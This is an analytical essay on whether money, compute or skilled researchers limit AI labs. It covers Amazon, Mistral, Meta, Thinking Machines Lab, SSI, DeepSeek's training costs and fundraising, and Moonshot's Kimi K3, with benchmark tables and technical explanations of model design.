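Amazon entered later and has published less about its spending. Its new research team released its first model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, eleven months after Amazon set the team up, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). Amazon had already built a series of closed models called Nova. Ergo is a mixture of experts with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time, and it runs on chips that Amazon designed itself. Customers can rent it through Amazon's cloud or download it, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Giving the parameters away costs Amazon less than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI, since Amazon also earns money from the computers that run the model.

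Mistral has built its models with far less money. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in Paris in 2023, and its largest share sale up to that point raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. SpaceX's two tenants in Memphis will pay more than that in about two weeks once their leases reach full size. Mistral's Mixtral model, released in December 2023, briefly raised hopes that open-weight models would soon match GPT-4.

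Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with Mistral's newest large model and a dozen others. The first two columns below are independent results that Amazon copied from public leaderboards. The first covers automating office tasks, and the second is a chess-style rating for long office projects, based partly on head-to-head comparisons. Amazon ran the science test itself.

| Model | Developer | Office automation (AutomationBench-AA) | Office projects (AA-Briefcase) | Scientific research (Terminal-Bench Science) |
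|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 76.4 | 1783 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 73.3 | 1672 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 70.0 | 1615 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69.5 | 1797 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 68.5 | 1570 | 67.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 57.8 | 1347 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 49.7 | 1281 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 45.6 | 1321 | 9.0 |

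Ergo matches the leaders' models on office automation but completes less than a third as many scientific research tasks as Fable 5.2. It also falls further behind on the longest tasks in Amazon's own programming tests, whose tasks Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data. Ergo scored 65 on ordinary software work, compared with 59 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85 for Opus 5.5, but 21 on the longest tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 73. The office automation result alone would suggest that a new team can reach the frontier in a year.

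Mistral Large 4 beat Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic's previous generation, on both office tests, and beat Meta's open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, on all three tests. Meta has a better model than Muse Spark Open, so this doesn't put Mistral ahead of Meta. But it does show that a company with a few billion euros can still build models that would have been competitive not long ago, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the cost of matching an older model falls.

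### How long a bought place lasts

These cases may show that anyone with tens of billions of dollars can enter. SpaceXAI went from nothing to second place among developers in about three years, and Meta recovered from Llama 4 to reach third place on the index in just over a year. Two newcomers have temporarily matched or passed OpenAI's best public model on a respected index, although Vipra and Korinek had expected the main barrier to be at the frontier.

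Within weeks, though, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and by the end of October neither Grok nor Muse was in the top six. I would be careful about drawing conclusions from this, because the whole episode lasted about three months and the index changed in the middle of it. I would not be surprised by a reversal in the next ranking.

Google's position is harder to explain by money, because it owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but its best model was 8 points behind Opus 5.5 in October. Moonshot has a small fraction of Meta's chips, yet its model was 2 points ahead of Meta's standard Muse Wonder, so capital alone does not determine how the labs rank.

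The second reading, that even tens of billions of dollars do not secure a lasting place, fits the record better, but a large fortune does pay for repeated attempts. SpaceXAI has more than twice the compute in Memphis that it had at the end of 2025, though tenants use much of it, and Meta can pay for another generation of models out of its advertising profits. A start-up that fell as far behind after one release might not get another attempt.

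## Whether skilled researchers are the scarcer input

Meta and Google both had plenty of chips when they fell behind, so something besides compute seems to have held them back. The usual explanation is a shortage of skilled researchers. On this view, only a few hundred people know how to build a frontier model, most of them work for the leading labs, and a newcomer can buy chips far more easily than it can hire these researchers.

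Building a single frontier model takes roughly a few hundred people. OpenAI credited 284 people for GPT-4, and Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 265 authors on the safety document for o1. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 197, of whom 148 were researchers and engineers. Most of the others labelled data or did business and compliance work. Roughly a dozen companies have now built models at or near the frontier, so perhaps two or three thousand people have worked on one. Far fewer people may be able to direct such a project. Only 31 people were authors on all five main papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025.

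### Meta's offers in 2025

After releasing Llama 4, Meta spent heavily to recruit the people it lacked. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new lab. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg also hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire.

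Many researchers accepted Meta's offers. Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, became chief scientist of Meta's new lab. A few recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks, and Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's older AI research group, left at the end of the year to start his own company. About fifteen months after the hiring began, Meta's Muse Spark reached third place on the Intelligence Index.

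Meta's experience is the best evidence that a shortage of skilled researchers can limit a lab more than a shortage of chips, because Meta had failed with plenty of chips before it hired new researchers. But the recruits probably also had more compute than the Llama team did. Epoch AI thinks Meta may have shifted more of its own chips to frontier models after the hiring, and Meta began renting extra compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025.

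The size of the offers makes more sense next to a compute bill. Suppose a researcher costs $100 million over four years, or $25 million a year, and repays it by making research compute more productive:

value of the researcher per year = research compute per year × gain in efficiency

If a lab spends $13 billion a year on research compute (the lower estimate for Anthropic), a 0.2% gain in efficiency is worth $26 million. A lab that spends $200 million would need a 12.5% gain to justify paying a researcher $25 million. One good idea about training could plausibly deliver a 0.2% gain, but very few people could deliver 12.5% every year. High pay is therefore partly a result of abundant compute. OpenAI's stock of compute grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which helps explain why offers of this size appeared when they did.

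### Companies founded by well-known researchers

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 with several former colleagues. It raised $2 billion that year at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released anything, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, an open-weight mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time.

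Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch. The company wrote that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it mainly as a base that customers can adapt. The figures below come from the company's own comparison, which uses outside results where it could find them.

| Model | Developer | Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | Office work (GDPval-AA, rating) |
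|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 53.3% | 80.0% | 1760 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47.2% | 64.6% | 1748 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 40.1% | 62.1% | 1514 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 35.9% | 55.4% | 1307 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 35.9% | 58.6% | 1190 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 29.7% | 54.3% | 1238 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 29.4% | 50.7% | 1009 |

The programmer Simon Willison also thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open-weight models. The company got there quickly, about a year and a half after starting, and its experienced staff probably saved it a good deal of time. But people who had helped run OpenAI still produced a model well behind OpenAI's, and behind Z.ai's.

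Thinking Machines has also struggled to keep its staff. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI three months later. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that Weng followed them in July 2026, citing her health. Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November.

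Investors were still interested in Thinking Machines Lab. In September the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November it announced that it was seeking $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, and on the same day it released a second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small (DoNews, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*).

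Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has kept its team small and its work secret. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross left a year later and joined Meta. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI had raised $7 billion by mid-2026, when 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, which is over $200 million per person. SSI still hadn't released a model in late August, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one might be close.

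SSI plans to skip intermediate products, so its lack of a model doesn't show that its research has failed. Its requests for compute are more informative. Sutskever believes that enlarging today's language models brings diminishing returns, and he is looking for a method that learns more like the brain. Even so, in July 2026 he took a large investment from Nvidia, reportedly $5 billion, and said that SSI had research worth scaling up and needed a large Nvidia computer to do it (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Google had already been supplying it with chips "in significant quantities", The Decoder reported. Nvidia gains a customer from the deal, so its investment is weak evidence of the quality of SSI's research. But SSI has one of the field's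 most celebrated researchers and more money per employee than almost any company, and it has chosen to spend on chips.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

If the necessary people were concentrated in a few American companies, Chinese labs would have had to recruit them from there. Zegart and Johnston, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, checked whether DeepSeek had done so. They looked up the 223 people named on its five main papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, and found affiliations for 201 of them.

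| Group | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Any Chinese affiliation, past or present | 197 | 98% |
| In China in 2025 | 171 | 85% |
| Only ever affiliated with Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| Any American affiliation, past or present | 49 | 24% |
| In the United States in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 authors with experience in the United States, 31 had spent only one year there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua University supplied the most authors.

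Zegart and Johnston found that the typical DeepSeek author had a publication record similar to that of the typical o1 author, although press accounts had described DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. OpenAI had a few far more famous people, so the average o1 author had 4,403 citations and the average DeepSeek author 1,059, but the medians were 338 and 249. The median h-index, the largest number *h* for which a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, was 6 at OpenAI and 7 at DeepSeek.

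These figures are uncertain, partly because OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other scientists of the same name. It lists an average of 61 publications per DeepSeek author, a lot for a young engineer, and the American affiliations include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas. Such errors would inflate the citation counts and the number of authors who seem to have worked abroad, so the true share trained only in China may be higher than 55%. However, OpenAlex would not show a degree or job abroad that led to no publication, which biases the share upward. Citations are also a poor measure of engineering skill, and many researchers at closed companies no longer publish.

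The pattern has lasted as DeepSeek has grown. By April 2026 its seven main papers had 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (54%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China. DeepSeek is only one company, but it shows that a lab can come close to the frontier with a workforce trained mostly in China.

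### Moves between the two countries

Some senior researchers have moved directly from American labs to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead model research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Researchers like these know which methods the leading labs use and which ones those labs tried and dropped.

Both governments have made such moves harder. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. That May the American government said it would revoke some Chinese students' visas, although it soon softened its position. In September it imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

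Both sets of rules help Chinese labs keep researchers. The leading American labs pay so much more that, with open borders, they could outbid Chinese labs for many of their staff. A researcher who cannot leave China, or cannot get an American visa, stays available to a Chinese employer at a lower salary. The Hoover Institution adds that visa limits on students could speed up the training of researchers within China while reducing American influence over them.

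### How know-how spreads, and what stays behind

Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, shows how much know-how now spreads between labs without anyone changing jobs. Its mixture-of-experts design largely follows the one that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3, including the method for sharing work evenly among the experts. For the first stage of post-training, Thinking Machines Lab, a company of former OpenAI staff, used example answers written by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, another Chinese lab.

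Copying supplied only part of Inkling. The generated examples used a small fraction of the post-training compute. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made over 30 million attempts at tasks. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, found several features in Inkling that he had seldom seen elsewhere, including a different way of representing word order.

Published papers help less with running very large training jobs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Engineers have to find the faulty part and restart from a saved copy quickly enough that the other chips don't sit idle. They also have to judge whether a sudden rise in the model's error will pass or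 is ruining the run. DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart V3's training from an earlier copy because of such a rise. Readers can learn from this that a smooth run is possible, but not how many failed attempts the team needed before it could manage one.

Experience can help a lab improve its models quickly. Thinking Machines Lab used better pretraining data and methods to train Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Inkling. It scored within about a point of Inkling on the exam and programming tests in the table above. It did much worse at recalling facts, scoring 21% against Inkling's 44%, so the better data and methods did not make up for its smaller size on every test.

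A newcomer can hire people who have learned these lessons elsewhere, as Meta did. Otherwise it has to learn them on its own chips, and a lab with only 2,000 chips will find it hard to learn how to work with 100,000. A lab that lacks compute therefore also lacks experience a year or two later.

### People or compute per researcher

In 2025, Meta was probably limited more by skilled researchers than by chips. The same may have been true of xAI, whose models kept improving after it rented out much of its compute. Both companies had more chips than they could use well.

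Most other developers are not in that position, and the evidence suggests that their main constraint is compute per researcher. Thinking Machines Lab and SSI began with celebrated staff and are now raising billions largely to get more chips. DeepSeek's researchers had publication records much like those of OpenAI's typical contributors, and China is training more such people every year. Building a model near the frontier seems to require at least about 150 competent researchers and engineers, a team that many large technology companies could assemble.

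At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 350 H100-equivalents for each person it had credited on GPT-4. If its research staff then grew fivefold, to about 1,400, its 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 came to roughly 1,200 per researcher, including chips that served customers. A team of 148, the number of researchers and engineers on DeepSeek's V3 paper, would need nearly 180,000 H100-equivalents to match that ratio. An American company with enough money could rent them, but a Chinese company would also have to get around export controls.

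## DeepSeek: what the low training costs covered

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 chips, and in December 2024 it put the cost at $5.576 million. V3 was roughly as good as GPT-4o, and the figure became the best-known evidence that a nearly leading model doesn't require a huge budget. Checks support the figure, but it covers only one training run at a company that probably had more than ten times as many chips.

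### The figures for V3 and R1

The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage and prices them at $2 each, an assumed rental rate, since the company used its own cluster. In a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek made the same calculation for R1, the reasoning model it had released that January.

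| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

A standard rule makes it possible to check the V3 figure. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition as text passes forward through the network, and the other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

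6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That works out to 343 trillion operations per second for each chip over 2.664 million chip-hours. An H800 can perform at most 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, or 1,979 trillion with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for most of the work. Utilisation was therefore about 35% of the 16-bit maximum, or 17% of the 8-bit maximum. The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, so the real rate was a little higher. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek's engineers reported 39% of the 16-bit maximum.

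These rates are ordinary. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1. That model has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 341 trillion operations per second per GPU, almost the same as V3's rate. To make an expensive run look this cheap, DeepSeek would have had to misstate the size of the model or the amount of text. Anyone can check the size by downloading V3, but the amount of text is known only from DeepSeek's own report.

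Nearly all of V3's saving over Llama came from its mixture-of-experts design. V3 used an eleventh of the parameters for each token and took about a twelfth of the chip-hours for pretraining. DeepSeek's other methods kept its chips about as busy as Meta's, even though the links between its chips were slower and the design needed far more communication.

R1's reported chip-hours are harder to check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for 198 hours and R1 for another 80, which accounts for nearly all of the 147,000 chip-hours. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems. Assuming an average of 8,000 tokens per attempt, with two operations per active parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the chips ran at about 3.5% of their 16-bit peak. That is a tenth of V3's rate, but generating long answers leaves chips idle much of the time, so the figure is believable.

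The $294,000 covers only the training that turned V3's base model into R1. A company without such a model would also have had to pay for the first rows of the table, which make up 95% of the total.

### Other spending and the January 2025 sell-off

DeepSeek said the V3 figure excluded earlier research and test runs on model designs, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a rental price for chip-hours, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting text. V3's post-training looks especially cheap at $10,000, partly because DeepSeek used answers from an R1-series model to teach V3 to reason, and the V3 table excludes the cost of training that model.

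DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips. High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng ran before he founded DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, by 2021. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Days later SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated a similar total but a different mix: about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, a much slower chip, some of them still on order. It put the cost of the servers, which DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

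Adding the A100s and converting by peak speed gives about 28,000 H100-equivalents. V3's final run would have used little more than 1% of what these chips could supply in a year, and renting them all for a year at $2 an hour would have cost almost $500 million. SemiAnalysis did not publish most of its evidence, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But even with half as many chips, the final run would have used a very small part of DeepSeek's compute. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about 14 times as many as DeepSeek. This gap is far smaller than a comparison of $5.6 million with OpenAI's budget suggests.

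DeepSeek's V3 training cost had been public for a month when R1 appeared on 20 January 2025 and matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek's app then rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that companies able to build such models for $6 million would stop spending billions of dollars on chips. Instead, the companies bought more chips, and Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer.

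Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that week that V3's training cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that costs fell about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat weaker than the American models it was compared with. He concluded that it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models to train. Amodei was a competitor and used the essay to call for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to downplay V3.

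But the figures from Cottier and colleagues support the same conclusion. If each of V3's chips cost $35,000, including its share of the servers and network, the chips lost about $3.6 million in value during the run, a little under a tenth of the $40 million estimated for GPT-4. In the 21 months between GPT-4's release and V3's, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen 11-fold if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about 90-fold if they improved tenfold. V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the slower trend, though probably not the faster one.

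### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 5.5% of them for any one token. Most of its layers consist of small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks 8 of 256 for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). A shared expert also processes every token. Spreading tokens evenly across the experts is difficult because an expert that receives more tokens early on learns faster and then receives still more, leaving the chips that hold the others idle.

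Earlier designs penalised uneven use of experts as part of the training objective, which interfered with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After every training step, it lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

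Mixtures of experts were several years old when DeepSeek used one in V3. Google had used one for translation in 2020, and Mixtral had made the design popular, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concluded that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek added the large number of small experts, the shared expert and the new balancing method. Moonshot copied most of DeepSeek's design for Kimi K2 within seven months, and Thinking Machines Lab later did the same for Inkling.

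Attention takes up a lot of memory. A model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, which it invented for V2 in May 2024, compresses both sets into one short list and reconstructs what the model needs. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, instead of the 32,768 it would store without compression. This makes generating answers cheaper, and therefore reinforcement learning too, but it did little to reduce the $5.3 million cost of pretraining. Moonshot adopted the method, while many other developers kept a simpler one in which groups of attention units share their keys and values.

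DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. These take half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers and in theory double the speed, but they cover a narrow range. If one value is unusually large, the software has to scale down all the values around it, and small differences between them disappear. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the values passing through the network, so that an extreme value could reduce precision only in its own group.

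A second problem was that H800 chips keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions, and kept the most sensitive operations, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

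DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. Inflection AI, an American start-up, had announced in November 2023 that it trained its Inflection-2 model in 8 bits on 5,000 H100s, but it didn't explain how, so other companies could learn more from DeepSeek. Four months after V3 was released, Meta reported using 8-bit arithmetic for its largest Llama 4 model. Nvidia had already announced that its next generation of chips would scale numbers in small groups without any special software.

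The last saving came from working around the slow links. V3's experts sit on many chips, so tokens have to move between chips, and at first moving data took about as long as computing with it. Links between chips in the same eight-chip server were about three times as fast as those between servers. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to no more than four servers, and only once to each, then used the faster links inside the server to pass it to the right experts. A scheduling program called DualPipe ran two batches of text through the model in opposite directions, so the chips could compute with one batch while moving data for the other. DeepSeek also reserved part of each chip for communication.

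DualPipe was new, although it built on earlier scheduling methods, and DeepSeek released its code in February 2025. A chip shortage encouraged DeepSeek to develop it, but it mostly recovered performance lost to slower chips. Companies with full-speed chips, including American labs, have less need of it because they didn't lose that performance.

### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes in April 2026. The first four columns below come from the V3 report and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the last is calculated using the same rule of six operations.

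| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

V4-Pro took about three times as many operations to train as V3. At V3's speed and price, its pretraining would have cost about $16 million, still a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. V4-Flash took fewer operations than V3, but its base model scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests than the base model of V3.2, a later, improved version of V3.

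Most of V4's new methods deal with long texts, which matter for agents that work on a task for hours. Some layers merge the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens, then use only the most relevant merged entries. Others merge much longer stretches and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per new token and a tenth of the memory that V3.2 needs. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* finds that the model uses about 2% of the memory that a common design needs.

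DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months. V4-Pro's output cost $3.48 per million tokens at launch, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

In September DeepSeek replaced both versions with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one (DeepSeek, 2026). The company had found it better, faster and cheaper than V4-Pro, and moved V4-Pro's customers to it until a larger V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek's list of releases did not include V4.1-Pro as of mid-November (DeepSeek, 2026). The stored keys and values now take up 1/437 as much space as in the company's first model, according to its Chinese announcement (DeepSeek, 2026).

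V4.1-Flash stands out more for its low price than for its performance. It led DeepSeek's charts for software engineering and automation, but Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, noted that it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, described early outside tests that also favoured it for value rather than capability. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, it scored 25 points below Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek no longer clearly leads even on price, now that Meta, which has far more chips, has released Muse Ember.

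The price list also suggests that DeepSeek is short of chips. Prices are twice as high at busy times as at quiet ones, which makes sense if the company cannot serve everyone at once.

### Liang's change of mind about money

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. High-Flyer paid for the research, and in 2025 the fund returned almost 57% and managed over 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion), according to DoNews' *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (2026). Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the problem, and that money never had been. In the same interview he estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute to match the best foreign ones, because their training methods and their use of data were each half as efficient. The estimate is surprising given DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency, but it predates V3.

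Liang began to raise money in the spring of 2026. The first round reportedly brought in over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June. Liang put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. DoNews also lists the state's main semiconductor fund among the investors. Outside investors got no votes and cannot sell for five years. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told them he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, so they had little reason to expect quick profits.

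DeepSeek's second funding round was twice as large as its first. The company initially sought another 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion, according to reports collected in November by Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the amount, but registration records show that the new investors' vehicle holds 17.3% of the company, a stake worth about 106 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) also cited a report that the round had closed at nearly double its target. The two rounds total roughly $23 billion.

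The new money is mainly for compute, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), which mentions a large data centre that DeepSeek is building at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes DeepSeek's data-centre plans as gigawatt-scale and says that the company is reportedly looking into designing its own chips. Huxiu also quotes widely circulated but unauthenticated notes of an investor meeting, in which Liang hoped to spend the money within half a year. That would be hard, because DeepSeek cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips and has to rely partly on Huawei's.

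### Why a low-cost lab needs billions

The fundraising doesn't show that the V3 figure was false. Even V4-Pro's pretraining, at $16 million, would use less than a thousandth of the $23 billion. Liang must want the rest for much larger models and for what the V3 figure left out, such as experiments, longer reinforcement learning and chips to serve customers. An analyst cited by Global Times thinks DeepSeek is already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027.

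A gigawatt would run about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025. That is over 400 times as many as DeepSeek needed to train V3, and about half as many as OpenAI was renting then. A gigawatt would run fewer H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips, which are less efficient.

Efficiency let DeepSeek catch up on the profits of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, but those profits are too small to keep it close to a frontier that moves this fast. If High-Flyer keeps a fifth of its investors' gains, which is a common fee, a year as good as 2025 would earn it about $1 billion. That was enough for DeepSeek in 2024, when its chips would have rented for about $500 million a year. Anthropic now spends at least $13 billion a year on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. DeepSeek's methods can't make up for a difference that large, because the leading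 labs are free to use them too.

Even $23 billion would pay Anthropic's compute bill for only about seven months at its third-quarter rate. DeepSeek can make the money last longer by spending less than the leaders, but it doesn't yet earn enough from sales to replace what it spends. Huxiu estimated in August that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of little more than $2 billion, compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek has reportedly talked to bankers about selling shares in Shanghai, perhaps in 2027, and Liang will probably need that money too.

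## Moonshot AI: how Kimi K3 came close to the frontier

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, took most of Kimi K2's design from DeepSeek and then built a successor, Kimi K3, that was almost three times as large. It announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the parameters on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. K3 came within three points of the best model available on the Intelligence Index. More than half of its improvement over K2 probably came from extra compute, although some commentators took K3 as evidence that efficiency matters more than spending.

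K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. K2 had 1 trillion and used 32 billion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). K3 can read images as well as text, and its context window holds up to a million tokens. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), set the price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3's predecessor, K2.6, cost $0.95 and $4. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, noted that no Chinese lab had released a more expensive model than K3.

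### Kimi Delta Attention

Ordinary attention compares each new token with the stored keys and values of all earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs twice the memory and about four times the computation. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces this growing store with a fixed-size grid of 128 by 128 numbers for each of a layer's 96 attention heads, which search the text in parallel.

The newsletter codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains how a head updates its grid *S*. For each token it computes a key *k*, a value *v* and a writing strength β between 0 and 1. It first fades old information by multiplying each of the 128 rows by its own factor, which gives *S′*. Then it writes:

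new *S* = *S′* + β*k*(*v* − *k*·*S′*)

The term *k*·*S′* is the value the grid already returns for this key. The head subtracts it and puts the new value in its place. Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 5, and both lines produce the same key. When the model looks the variable up, a grid that only adds would return 8, while KDA with β = 1 returns 5.

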